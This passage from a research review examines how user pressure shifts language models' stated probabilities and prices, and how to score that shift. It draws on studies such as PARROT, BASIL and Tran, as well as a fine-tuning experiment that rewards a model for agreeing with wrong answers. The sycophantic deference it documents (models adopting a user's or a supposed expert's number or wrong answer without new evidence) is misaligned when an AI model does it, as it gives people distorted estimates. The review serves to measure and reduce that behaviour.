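Claude changed its recommended price very easily. In one conversation, it recommended $48 for a shirt, then switched to $160 after learning that an intern had suggested that price. It also moved the shirt from the premium category to the luxury one, citing the cotton and certification already in the brief. Someone who read only the final reply couldn't tell where the number came from.

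Repeating the $160 price added no information, but it raised the rate at which Claude adopted that price from 12.6% to 83.4%. Claude adopted a $10 price much less often, perhaps because a price below the cost of making the shirt is plainly a mistake.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that both Claude and ChatGPT move more when a price is suggested after their first answer than when it is in the first prompt. The figures clearly support this for Claude but are mixed for ChatGPT. Suggesting $26 in the first prompt lowered ChatGPT's average by $8.30, while challenging its first answer once with the same price lowered the average by less than 30 cents. At $70, about 69% of ChatGPT's answers were within two dollars of the suggestion after five challenges, compared with 85% when the suggestion was in the first prompt. At $47 the pattern reversed, with about 72% after five challenges and 49% when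 the suggestion was in the first prompt. Counting only exact matches understates the effect of a price in the first prompt, because ChatGPT often moved close to that price without repeating it.

The experiment can't show the effect of "Are you sure?" alone, because the question always came with a suggested price. It also included no neutral follow-ups. A complete test would continue copies of the same conversation with the question alone, the suggested price alone, both together, and a neutral request. This would show whether Claude changes its answer in response to the challenge, the new number, or only the combination.

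Both models' answers depended on who suggested the price. After one challenge, ChatGPT adopted the $47 price in 4% of conversations when it came from an intern and 63% when it came from McKinsey. Claude adopted nearby prices almost every time, regardless of the source, but its adoption rate for $100 ranged from 43% for an intern to 90% for the "previous analysis". Giving experts more weight is reasonable in principle, but it doesn't explain one result. When an intern suggested $58, ChatGPT's own usual price, in the first prompt, ChatGPT's average rose to $63.04. Discounting an intern's opinion should have left the price unchanged.

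For the two highest prices below $1,000, Claude usually either adopted the suggestion exactly or stayed near its first answer. An average can obscure this split. For example, if a model first answers 40%, the user suggests 90%, and the model switches to 90% in 60% of conversations and stays at 40% in the rest, its average answer is 70%, even though it may never have given that answer. Pressure tests on probabilities should therefore report the share of answers that match the user's number along with the average shift in log-odds.

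The results are also weak evidence of how common the problem is, because Cohen and Hage-Youssef dropped the one model that showed little or no response to suggested prices. They excluded this third model, Gemini 3 Flash, for giving unreliable answers.

### Holding on to an answer and giving it up

Claude and ChatGPT differed in a way that resembles two tendencies in earlier research on disagreement. According to Cohen and Hage-Youssef's summary, a 2025 study by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found that models are overconfident in their first answers and resist changing them, yet can give too much weight to advice that contradicts them. ChatGPT's responses look like the first tendency, since $26 had almost no effect on them after it had named its own price. Claude's sudden switches look like the second.

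These tendencies can cancel in an average, so a researcher needs to vary whether the model can see its first answer. Suppose a model gives the bill 40% and the user then says 80%. If the model moves to 60% with its first answer visible and to 70% in a copy of the conversation with that answer removed, having answered made it more resistant. If it moves further when the answer is visible, being contradicted may itself have an effect. Both versions need the same information about the bill. The researcher should also vary when the opposing opinion appears, since Cohen and Hage-Youssef cite a 2026 study by Ben Natan and Tsur in which models yielded more to an opposing opinion they had just read.

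### Demanding a particular probability

None of the experiments in this section tested a direct demand for a specific probability, such as "Just say 90%", though other experiments may have. SWAY and the Pander Score did not elicit probabilities, and Harshavardhan's follow-ups were meant to be neutral. The pricing study comes closest because its users named a value, but they presented it as someone's opinion and did not order the model to write it.

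A demand such as "Just say 90%" contains an anchor, suggests what the user believes, asks for a short answer, and gives an instruction that the model may simply follow. Asking the model to "Just say a number" controls for the request to be brief, and showing it a 90 from a random-number generator controls for the anchor. If the model answers 90% to "Just say 90%" and 10% to "Just say 10%", it is following instructions, and its answers contain no information about the bill.

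A model may follow the instruction without changing its estimate. To check, the researcher can ask in the same conversation, "What is your own estimate?" Suppose the model first writes 90% in 70 of 100 conversations, but its average answer to the follow-up question is 42%. In that case, the demand changed the model's first answer but left its estimate close to the 40% baseline.

If the second answer stays at 90%, the demand may have changed the model's estimate, or the model may be keeping its answer consistent with the number it just wrote. A further control can help separate these explanations. The user first asks the model to type "90%" as a test of the display, without mentioning the bill, and then asks for the probability that the bill will pass. If the answers are still near 90%, having the number in the conversation is enough to cause the shift, and the user's demand may have added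 little.

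## Scoring calibration under pressure

To find out whether pressure from a user makes a model's stated probabilities less accurate, a researcher needs questions with known outcomes, pressure in both directions, and separate scores for each direction. Measuring only how far the probabilities move doesn't show whether they became less accurate.

### One test, both directions

The researcher starts with resolved claims whose outcomes the model hasn't seen and records the model's initial probability for each. In separate copies of the conversation, the user then pushes for a higher probability, pushes for a lower one, or, as a control, just asks for the estimate again. None of these messages adds evidence, so the model's estimate shouldn't change.

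Evaluators should test every claim, true or false, with pressure in both directions. If the budget allows only one direction per claim, they should choose it at random. Otherwise the direction of the pressure can correlate with the correct answer, and a model that gives in to the user will look well or badly informed depending on how often the user is right.

For each direction, the researcher reports the average shift in log-odds relative to the control copy, the Brier score, the ECE and a signed error. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the signed error the calibration gap:

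Calibration gap = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

The gap is the Brier formula without the square. It is positive when the stated probabilities are too high on average and negative when they are too low.

### A worked example

Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true and the model gives each one a 60% probability at baseline. The model is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24. The researcher then applies upward pressure to a random half of the claims and downward pressure to the rest. In each half, 60% of the claims are true. The model moves to 75% under upward pressure and to 45% under downward pressure.

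The average stated probability is still 60%, so the calibration gap over all 100 claims is zero. But the gap is +15 points in the upward half and −15 in the downward half. The Brier score is 0.2625 in both halves (0.6 × 0.0625 + 0.4 × 0.5625 in the upward half and 0.6 × 0.3025 + 0.4 × 0.2025 in the downward half). Someone who looked only at average confidence would conclude that pressure had no effect.

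Suppose the user always pushes toward the truth, upward on the 60 true claims and downward on the 40 false ones, and the model moves by the same 15 points. The Brier score falls to 0.6 × 0.0625 + 0.4 × 0.2025 = 0.1185, about half the baseline score, even though the model is exactly as deferential as before.

| Direction of the pressure | Average stated probability | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
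| None (baseline) | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Random | 60% | 0.2625 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Always toward the truth | 63% | 0.1185 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Always away from the truth | 57% | 0.4065 | 0.63 | 0 |

When the user is always right, the Brier score and the AUC improve but the ECE gets worse, because all the claims at 75% are true and all those at 45% are false. A researcher could therefore report that pressure helped or hurt, depending on the measure, even though the model only repeated part of the user's opinion.

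Scoring each direction separately also matters when the baseline is miscalibrated. If the model states 75% for each of the same 100 claims, downward pressure to 60% improves its Brier score from 0.2625 to 0.24, and upward pressure to 90% worsens it to 0.33. The improvement is accidental, as it was in BASIL, where deference reduced the error of models that had updated too little.

### How many claims the test needs

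In the worked example, upward pressure raises the average Brier score by 0.0225. A true claim's score falls by 0.0975 and a false claim's rises by 0.2025, so the changes have a standard deviation of 0.147. With 100 claims, the standard error of the average change is 0.0147 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.006 to 0.051, so even a 15-point shift on every claim would not produce a statistically significant change in the Brier score. If each claim receives only one direction of pressure, the change reaches two standard errors at about 170 claims.

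Testing every claim under pressure in both directions is far more efficient. The two changes in Brier score are −0.0975 and +0.1425 for a true claim, and +0.2025 and −0.1575 for a false one. Both pairs average 0.0225, so chance differences in outcomes cancel. In general, shifting a claim's stated probability up and down by d raises its average Brier score by d², whatever the outcome. Real shifts are less regular, but much of the noise still cancels.

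Knowing the outcomes adds little when pressure shifts a model's stated probabilities symmetrically, because the score then worsens by the square of the shift. Outcomes matter when the baseline is miscalibrated or when pressure moves the probabilities more easily in one direction.

To get an interval from real data, the researcher draws claims at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recomputes every score, and repeats this several thousand times. Each drawn claim keeps all its answers, from every condition and repeated run. Treating 100 claims with three conditions and five runs each as 1,500 independent answers would make the interval much too narrow. Related claims should also be drawn together. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, a study of stock return forecasts, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) resampled whole trading dates because stocks on the same date tend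 to move together.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to detect small changes in calibration. Sahoo rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, then tested it on 1,000 plain multiple-choice questions. The trained model's ECE was 0.103 (95% interval 0.082 to 0.135), against 0.097 (0.075 to 0.126) for the original model. The difference was not significant (p = 0.38), so the experiment does not show the collapse described in the title. Sahoo measured confidence using token probabilities, and the test questions contained no user opinion, so the trained model's calibration could still have become much worse under pressure.

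### Refusals and unreadable answers

Pressure can change how often a model answers as well as what it answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at baseline. Under pressure, it gets 45 right and 15 wrong and replies "uncertain" to 40. Its accuracy under pressure is 45% if the total includes the uncertain replies, but 75% if the researcher drops them. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) keeps them in the total when comparing accuracy with and without pressure, and also tests how models respond to users whose beliefs are correct.

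For the Brier score, a missing probability on a true-or-false claim can count as 50%, which gives a score of 0.25. But the same substitution would distort the measured shift in probability under pressure. If the baseline was 60%, it would record a ten-point drop that never happened. Evaluations should therefore calculate shifts only from claims with a readable number in every condition, and report how many answers are missing in each. A refusal also doesn't necessarily express doubt. In the benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, most of the refusals on questions about exact words in books were about copyright.

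*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) documents several ways that errors in reading models' outputs can pass for effects. One model ran out of space while still reasoning, and 96% of its cut-off replies had no readable confidence. Another kept writing after its answer, which made the automatic scoring miss some correct answers and changed 9% to 19% of the model's labels after the follow-up. In an older results file, confidences that were already between 0 and 1 had been divided by 100. This made every confidence close to zero, so the ECE was close to the model's accuracy.

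A result that would make no sense for any model can be a sign of a scoring error. In Tran's main test, 15 answers went from correct to "wrong" after the user supplied the correct answer. In at least 80% of such cases across the study, the first answer already matched the correct one under looser rules, so the problem was mostly in how answers were matched.

### When the answer changes too

Most published tests measure a model's confidence in its own answer rather than the probability it assigns to a fixed claim. Under pressure, the model may switch answers, and its stated confidence then refers to the new answer. If a model answers Paris with 80% confidence and later answers Lyon with 80% confidence, its confidence score is unchanged, but its probability for Paris must have fallen to 20% or less.

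Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, ran what they describe as the first study of how sycophancy affects confidence estimates. They used 3,900 factual and reasoning questions and 800 unfinished conversations whose outcomes the models had to predict. Each question appeared once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a random incorrect one. They could simulate users who were right anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time by dropping some of these replies.

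Accuracy rose or fell depending on whether users' suggestions were right. When predicting conversations, Llama 3.1 8B lost 45 percentage points of accuracy if every suggestion was wrong and gained 31 if every suggestion was right. The Brier score measures how well confidence predicts whether an answer is right. For confidence that models stated in words, this score improved both when users were always right (by 0.12) and when they were always wrong (by 0.08). It improved by only 0.01 when users were right a quarter of the time.

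A likely reason is that the researchers rescaled the confidence figures for each mix of users. Errors are easier to predict when nearly every answer is wrong, and the Brier skill score removes that advantage.

Sicilia and colleagues then adjusted the rescaling for the user's behaviour, a method they call SyRoUP. The usual approach, Platt scaling, fits a line from the raw confidence Z to the log-odds that the answer is right. SyRoUP gives each kind of user a separate line:

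ln[P/(1 − P)] = αZ + β + γᵤ + δᵤZ

P is the adjusted probability that the answer is correct, α and β are the ordinary slope and intercept, and γᵤ and δᵤ are corrections for user type u. The four types are a user who suggests nothing, one who suggests an answer without saying how sure they are, one who claims to be about 20% sure, and one who claims about 80%.

The gains were small and depended on whether users' confidence matched their accuracy. When users who claimed 80% confidence were right 80% of the time and those who claimed 20% were right 20% of the time, SyRoUP raised the Brier skill score in the conversation task from −0.6% to 5.0% for token probabilities and from 1.0% to 2.2% for stated confidence. When users were right half the time regardless of the confidence they claimed, the score for stated confidence fell from 0.9% to 0.1%. The corrections reflect how reliable each type of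 user was in the fitting data, so they could mislead with a different group of users. They also adjust only the estimate derived from the model's confidence, so its answers remain as deferential as before.

Only 1.5% of the models' written explanations sampled by Sicilia and colleagues mentioned relying on the user's suggestion, so reading a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for comparing paired runs.

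### Pressure that is always wrong

*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) is a larger test that put 1,302 multiple-choice questions to 22 models, once plainly and once with a supposed expert vouching for a wrong option. With the expert's claim added, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. On average, its token probability for the right option fell by 0.51 and its probability for the expert's option rose by 0.69. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 78% to 76%, and the same two probabilities moved by 0.01 and 0.02.

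PARROT mainly measures the follow rate, the share of answers that match the expert's wrong option. It was 94% for the smallest Qwen model, 80% for GPT-4, 10% for GPT-4.1 and 4% for GPT-5. However, the rate includes answers where the model had already chosen that wrong option before the expert spoke, which make up 35 of GPT-5's 47 matches. When only changed answers are counted, the rate is 71% for GPT-4, 3.8% for GPT-4.1 and 0.9% for GPT-5. Answers that were already wrong therefore account for most of the apparent deference in the most resistant models, but little of it in models that usually give in.

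Because the expert in PARROT is always wrong, the best strategy is to treat every suggestion as evidence against that option. A model that did this would gain accuracy but would be as easy to manipulate as one that defers to the expert. A matching set of prompts with correct suggestions would reveal this strategy.

PARROT's calibration figures show why an ECE needs a sanity check. GPT-4 switched from a right answer to the expert's wrong one on 698 questions, and Celebi and colleagues report that its ECE on these questions fell from 0.102 to 0.044. Since all 698 final answers were wrong, an ECE of 0.044 against the truth would mean an average confidence of about 4%, but GPT-4's average confidence in them was about 95%. Celebi and colleagues must therefore have compared confidence with something other than correctness, and they warn that the drop reflects overconfidence in wrong answers. Calibration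 is in any case meaningless when answers are grouped by whether they were right, because a group of wrong answers is calibrated only at 0% confidence.

### Newer results that disagree

Two studies from 2026 tested the stated confidence of the same model on questions from the same trivia collection, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose in one and fell in the other. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a factual question, then tried to persuade them to change their answer. Across three question sets, the ECE of stated confidence rose in eight of nine comparisons. For Qwen2.5 7B on the trivia questions, it rose from 0.436 to 0.582, while in Tran's test of that model it fell from 0.497 to 0.375.

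Tran's figures show that the fall in ECE was not an improvement. Before the pressure, stated confidence averaged 0.28 and 59% of the answers were right. Afterwards, confidence averaged 0.10 and 44% were right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew slightly, from 31 to 34 points of underconfidence. ECE fell anyway because it equals the average gap when all the bins err in the same direction and exceeds it when they err in both. Some answers were overconfident and others underconfident before the pressure, but nearly all were underconfident afterwards. The two studies also asked for confidence and applied pressure in different ways, and either difference could explain the rest of the disagreement.

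Tran took three other measures from the same conversations. One was the average token probability of the answer. Another was a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity during its first answer to predict whether that answer was right. The last was the token probability of "true" when the model judged its own answer. On 195 questions where the user rejected the first answer and proposed a wrong one, the results were:

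| Measure | ECE before | ECE after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.375 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.230 | 0.411 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | 0.118 | 0.260 | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Token probability of "true" | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.852 | 0.862 |

A researcher could use the same conversations to argue that pressure improves calibration, ruins it or has no effect, depending on the measure. Tran found patterns in other models that differ from the one in the table, but the measures gave conflicting results there too, so a claim about calibration under pressure has to name the measure.

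Tran's experiment also comes close to the worked example, because users supplied correct answers in one condition and wrong answers in another. On 200 trivia questions, the model's initial accuracy was 59.5%. It rose to 84.5% when the user rejected the first answer and gave the correct one, and fell to 44.5% when the user gave a wrong one. Stated confidence dropped by 0.15 with the correct answers and by 0.17 with the wrong ones.

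Most of that drop came from asking the model to answer again, which alone lowered its stated confidence by 0.10. The pressure from the user's suggestion accounts for the remaining 0.05 to 0.07. The request to answer again wasn't perfectly neutral, since it told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. The general fall in stated confidence did not appear in other model families, so correcting for it requires a control run on the same model.

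The answer a user names matters more than the objection. When the user offered no alternative, "I think that's wrong" made Qwen abandon 71 correct answers but fix only 12 wrong ones. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested such objections, using "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" on 200 reasoning and mathematics problems. They count justified corrections separately from unjustified changes, which matters because equal numbers of each would leave accuracy unchanged. For stated probabilities, the equivalent is to report the shifts on true and false claims separately.

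### Questions that no outcome will soon settle

Researchers can test a set of stated probabilities for coherence, meaning whether it obeys the rules of probability. This works even when nobody can compute a Brier score, as with the probability that a model is conscious or that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2060. BASIL tested coherence using Bayes' rule, and the Pander Score's judges passed a check on claims and their negations. Simpler tests need only a few extra questions, each asked in its own conversation.

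Take the claim that AI systems will cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by a given year:

| Test | Questions | Rule | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | It will happen by 2060; it will not happen by 2060 | The probabilities add up to 100% | 15% and 95% |
| Deadlines | It will happen by 2040; it will happen by 2060 | The earlier date can't have the higher probability | 12% and 8% |
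| Anchors | By 2060, after a random 10; by 2060, after a random 60 | The probabilities are equal, apart from variation between runs | 9% and 21% |

The deadline rule holds because anything that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2060. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used ten such rules, including negation, consequences such as the deadline rule, and agreement between paraphrases. The anchor test extends the paraphrase rule, since a random number changes neither the question nor the evidence.

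Paleka and colleagues, like Andrews and Sarkar, measure how incoherent a set of answers is by imagining someone betting against the model. If a model gives the catastrophe 15% and its absence 95%, a bettor can sell it a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.10 and will have to pay out exactly $1, whatever happens. Such a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar use the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which here is $0.10 on two $1 bets, or 0.05. This also means that the model would have to change at least one answer by at least five percentage points to make the answers coherent.

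Like log-odds, the measure of Paleka and colleagues gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%. For a claim with stated probability p and a negation with stated probability q, it is:

Violation = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

If a model gives an event a probability of 50% and its negation 53%, the answers add up to 103% and the violation is about 0.001. Answers of 4% and 99% also add up to 103%, but the violation is about 0.010, because the 99% implies that the event has a probability of 1%, a quarter of the stated 4%. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed at 0.01 or more, which is also about the violation for 50% and 60%. For rare catastrophes, this measure is better than the sum because an error of three points can be most of the estimate.

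Small violations are normal because answers vary between runs. The researcher should average repeated runs before applying the rules, then check whether the violations under pressure exceed those at baseline.

### What coherence can detect

Coherence tests can detect effects of context that accuracy measures would miss. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of overlapping events, such as a stock's return tomorrow falling within a given range. Average guaranteed profits ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundredfold difference, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Profits differed significantly in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, and Brier scores in 32.

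Context affected the coherence of forecasts even from gpt-oss-120B, the model studied most closely. Details irrelevant to returns could raise its incoherence tenfold, from 0.002 to about 0.02, though that is still only about two percentage points. A relevant news headline also made its forecasts less coherent.

More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.91 in Andrews and Sarkar's study. Paleka and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 for some rules, such as those on conditional probabilities, but little relationship for others. These correlations compare models, so they don't show that a coherent answer to a particular question is right. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy some of the rules, the forecasts didn't become more accurate, or more coherent on the other rules.

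A forecaster can also be coherent but absurd. A model that states a 100% probability that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow breaks no rule of coherence, and neither does a model that answers 50% to every question.

Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers can measure a model's coherence now and compare it with its accuracy once the questions resolve. A set of catastrophe questions could allow the same comparison if it included near deadlines and smaller events, such as an AI-caused accident above a certain cost, though good forecasts of small accidents would be weak evidence that a model can forecast large ones.

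### Consciousness and catastrophe

A prompt that asks "What is the probability that you are conscious?" first has to define "conscious", for example as there being something it is like to be the model. Otherwise the model may take "conscious" to mean having experiences in one conversation and monitoring its own processing in another, and two answers that add up to 130% could both be reasonable.

Asking a model about both a claim and its negation helps separate two effects of an enthusiastic user. Suppose a model gives a 20% probability that it is conscious and an 80% probability that it is not. A user writes "I'm convinced you're conscious" before each question. If the answers become 45% and 55%, they still add up to 100%, and the model has moved toward the user's view. If they become 35% and 90%, they add up to 125%, and the model is partly agreeing with whatever claim the question contains.

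The 45% and 55% pass the negation test, so checking coherence within one conversation or one kind of user isn't enough. The researcher also has to compare the answers that different users receive. If a sceptic gets 5% and an enthusiast gets 45%, and neither has added any evidence, at least one of those numbers is 20 points or more from the probability the model's information supports. The comparison can't show which one, and averaging the two would only hide the problem.

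Feeling pain requires being conscious, so the model's being able to feel pain can't be more probable than its being conscious. Whether the model is conscious now is a question without a deadline, but a researcher can also ask whether any AI system will be conscious by 2030 and by 2050, using the same definition each time. The probability for 2050 should be at least as high as the one for 2030.

The catastrophe questions allow all three tests at once. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 4% by 2040 and 8% by 2060 after the random number 10, and 15% and 25% after the random number 60. Each pair looks fine on its own because the later deadline has the higher probability. The problem appears only when the pairs are compared, since the 2040 estimate after 60 is nearly twice the 2060 estimate after 10.

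An informal experiment posted on a forum gives a rough idea of how sensitive such answers can be. Its author asked GPT-4o for the probability that "AI alignment will be solved before 2040", using eight separate conversations for each version of the prompt. Telling the model that it was trying to reassure a researcher or policy-maker raised the estimate by nearly 30% (apparently percentage points). When the author repeated the question within a conversation, the estimates drifted down in the reassuring versions and up in the others.

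The experiment is small, "solved" has no agreed meaning, and GPT-4o may have followed the instruction to reassure without changing its estimate. A better version would define success, add an audience the model is told to warn, and ask in separate conversations for the probability that alignment will not be solved by 2040. If reassurance raised the probability of success and lowered the probability of failure by the same amount, the answers for each audience would be coherent, and the difference between the answers given to different audiences would measure the framing's effect.

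## Reducing the shift and answering a request for a specific number

Some remedies for a shifted probability take little effort, such as adding a sentence to the prompt. Asking in a separate conversation requires the model to generate another reply, recalibration requires a set of claims with known outcomes, and retraining requires access to the model itself. It makes sense to try the easiest remedies first, although added instructions have often worked poorly.

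### Instructions in the prompt

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested several prompts meant to reduce anchoring in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. One asked for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), and three others told the model to think about the relevant principles first, to ignore the anchor, or to reflect on its answer. None of these four worked on 12 questions in which the anchor came from an expert. Showing GPT-4 both a high and a low anchor did help, but only when its answer without an anchor fell between them.

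The position of the anchors would matter. Suppose a model's baseline for the bill is 40% and each anchor moves the answer a tenth of the way toward itself. Anchors of 20% and 80% would lower the answer by two points and raise it by four, giving 42%. Anchors of 60% and 80% would both raise it, giving 46%. The researcher therefore needs to know the baseline to choose suitable anchors, but could then report that baseline without using anchors at all.

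This is weak evidence about stated probabilities because the questions were about quantities and the models are old. The anchors were also informative, so some movement toward them may have been reasonable. In a signed review of the preprint, Aksoy (2025) noted that its questions came from a data set built for studying people and judged that the paper needed significant revision.

Other prompts have done little better. Kraishan's instruction to restate every number reduced anchoring by about a tenth, and Jhang's request for five estimates reduced it in one model but increased it in another. Owusu and Feldman found smaller shifts on questions where models were more certain, so supplying relevant facts might work better than any warning. This is only a guess, because they did not test adding facts.

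### Warning a forecaster about anchoring

The largest test of forecasting prompts included a warning about anchoring. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt only asked for a probability between 0% and 100%. Each of 37 other prompts added or changed an instruction. These are some of the results, with negative changes in the Brier score meaning better forecasts:

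| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0 | 13.4 |
| Think of how often the event would occur in similar cases | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Beware of anchoring | +0.001 | 11.9 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 | 17.5 |

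In the main analysis, only the last two differed significantly from the control, and both made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models also found small benefits from thinking about frequencies and starting from the base rate. Schoenegger and colleagues then tried 18 longer prompts on six models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None reliably improved the forecasts. A prompt written by expert human forecasters, which asks for odds under several conditions, raised the Brier score by 0.023.

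The Bayesian prompt, which told models to begin with a prior and update it on specific information, produced the most extreme forecasts of all 38 prompts. Telling a model to "use Bayes' rule" is therefore a tempting but risky remedy for deference. The researchers suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning. Asking for a base rate is a safer version of the idea. It gives the model a relevant starting number, and even its worst result showed no measurable harm.

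The warning about anchoring made no difference to accuracy, but none of the questions contained a planted anchor, so there may have been nothing for it to correct. It produced the forecasts closest to 50%. This effect could be mistaken for a correction of anchoring, because a warning that pulls every answer toward 50% would also move answers away from a high anchor.

To separate these effects, a researcher needs four prompts, one for each combination of anchor or no anchor and warning or no warning. Suppose the model answers 40% to the plain question and 46% after an anchor of 80. With the warning, it answers 42% without the anchor and 43% with it. The warning has reduced the anchor's effect from six points to one. Comparing the 43% with the plain 40% would have put the remaining effect at three points, but two of those come from the warning.

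### Estimating before the number arrives

The most dependable way to reduce the shift is to get the estimate in a separate conversation that contains the question and the evidence but leaves out the user's figure, opinion and hopes, because a model can't move toward a number it has never received. A user can open a new chat, and a developer can have the software remove the user's view, collect several fresh estimates and put their average into the reply.

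Asking for the estimate first in the same conversation is much less safe. Cohen and Hage-Youssef found that Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted a suggested price far more often after it had named its own price than when the suggestion was in the first prompt. At the last step of the developer's version, the model may also drift toward the user's 90% if it sees both that number and the separate estimate while writing the reply, so the software should insert the estimate itself and check that the final text contains it.

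Deciding what to remove from the user's message is difficult. "I want this to be 90%" can go, but "I've counted 52 votes out of 100" is evidence, which a filter that deleted every number would lose. One solution is to ask for two separate estimates, one from the question alone and one that adds the user's factual claims. If these are 40% and 70%, the claims raised the estimate by 30 percentage points, and the user's preferred figure affected neither estimate.

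Separation also leaves other biases in place. If the model's estimates are ten points too high even without an anchor, they will still be too high in a fresh conversation.

### Recalibrating the baseline

Recalibration adjusts a model's stated probabilities after the model has produced them. In BASIL, Atwell and colleagues tested a remedy that begins with isotonic regression, which replaces each stated probability with a value fitted to outcomes. The fitted value never falls as the stated probability rises.

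Suppose a model sorts 400 claims into four groups of 100, with probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the shares that turn out true are 10%, 45%, 35% and 60%. The share falls from the second group to the third, so the method pools those 200 claims and assigns both groups their average of 40%. The corrected values are 10%, 40%, 40% and 60%. In BASIL, the method reduced the average Brier score of the models' priors (their probabilities before any evidence) from 0.296 to 0.158 when the models stated a single percentage. Researchers should fit the corrected values on some claims and test them on others, because such a flexible method can fit chance variation.

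Suppose a model states a prior of 60% for a claim, and the correction lowers it to 40%. The model rates a piece of evidence as twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and it states 75% after seeing that evidence. This is coherent with the original prior, because odds of 1.5 times 2 give odds of 3, or 75%. With the corrected prior, Bayes' rule gives odds of 2/3 times 2, which is 4/3, or 57%. If the researcher corrects only the prior, the model's stated 75% is 18 points higher than the corrected prior implies.

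Odds-ratio scaling avoids this by applying the same correction to the later answer:

Corrected posterior odds = stated posterior odds × (corrected prior odds/stated prior odds)

Here the factor is (2/3)/1.5, or 0.44. Multiplying the posterior odds of 3 by 0.44 gives odds of 1.33, a probability of 57%, so the two answers agree again. Across BASIL's six models, correcting only the priors raised the average Bayesian error, while correcting both the priors and the posteriors reduced it, with and without a user's opinion. The method requires known outcomes only for the priors.

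Bayesian error fell only because Atwell and colleagues measured it in probability. Scaling multiplies the odds of both the stated and implied posteriors by the same factor, so the distance between them in log-odds doesn't change. A gap of 0.5 in log-odds covers 12 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but under 6 if it starts at 10%. The correction also cut the share of implied posteriors at exactly 0 or 1 from 16.7% to 4.9%.

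For the same reason, this kind of recalibration can't remove deference. It applies the same factor whether the user or a third party holds the opinion, so the factor cancels when the researcher compares the two. The reported user effects hardly changed, with Llama 3.2 3B's going from 0.624 to 0.613 and GPT-4o mini's staying at 0.075. A correction for deference has to depend on what the user said, as SyRoUP's does, so it may fail with a different group of users.

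### Training for coherence

Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, to update more coherently, using two methods that don't need known outcomes. For BayesSFT, they selected the 600 cases in which the model's answers when no opinion was given came closest to its own implied posteriors. They then trained it to give those same answers whether it was given no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's. For BayesDPO, they trained the model to prefer whichever of two possible answers was closer to the implied posterior.

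Both methods significantly reduced Bayesian error, but their effects on the shifts were mixed. These are the average shifts in log-odds:

| Version | Third-party effect | User effect | Total effect | Total effect, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 | 0.505 |
| BayesSFT | 0.657 | 0.120 | 0.776 | 0.774 |
| BayesDPO | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.696 | 0.344 |

BayesSFT reduced the user effect by about 90%, but mainly by making the model give more weight to other people's opinions. A third party's opinion had hardly affected the original model but shifted the trained one a long way. With five samples per question, the trained model's total shift was about 50% larger than the original's. BayesDPO lowered the total shift in both formats, by 40% and 32%, and is the better supported of the two methods.

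If the training had fully succeeded, neither speaker's opinion would have changed the answer, because the target was the same in all three conditions. A model that learned this target perfectly would ignore a stranger's opinion, but it would also ignore the opinion of a user who had counted the votes. It would also reproduce any error in the likelihoods used to calculate the target. The experiment covers one very small model, so it doesn't show how the same training would affect a current one.

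### Training a model to agree

Sahoo tested whether rewarding a model for agreement damages its calibration. Ordinary training could accidentally reward agreement if the people who rate replies prefer it. The experiment compared three versions of Qwen3-8B. One had no further training, another was trained on correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions, and the third was rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers to the same questions. During training, the third version wrote four replies to each prompt, and those with higher rewards were reinforced.

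A reply received +1 for agreeing, −1 for disagreeing and +0.2 for doing neither, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely". Each wrong answer proposed in a prompt was the correct answer to another question, so one prompt proposed Keanu Reeves as the painter of *The Dance Class*. Before training, the model replied that Reeves was an actor and suggested Degas.

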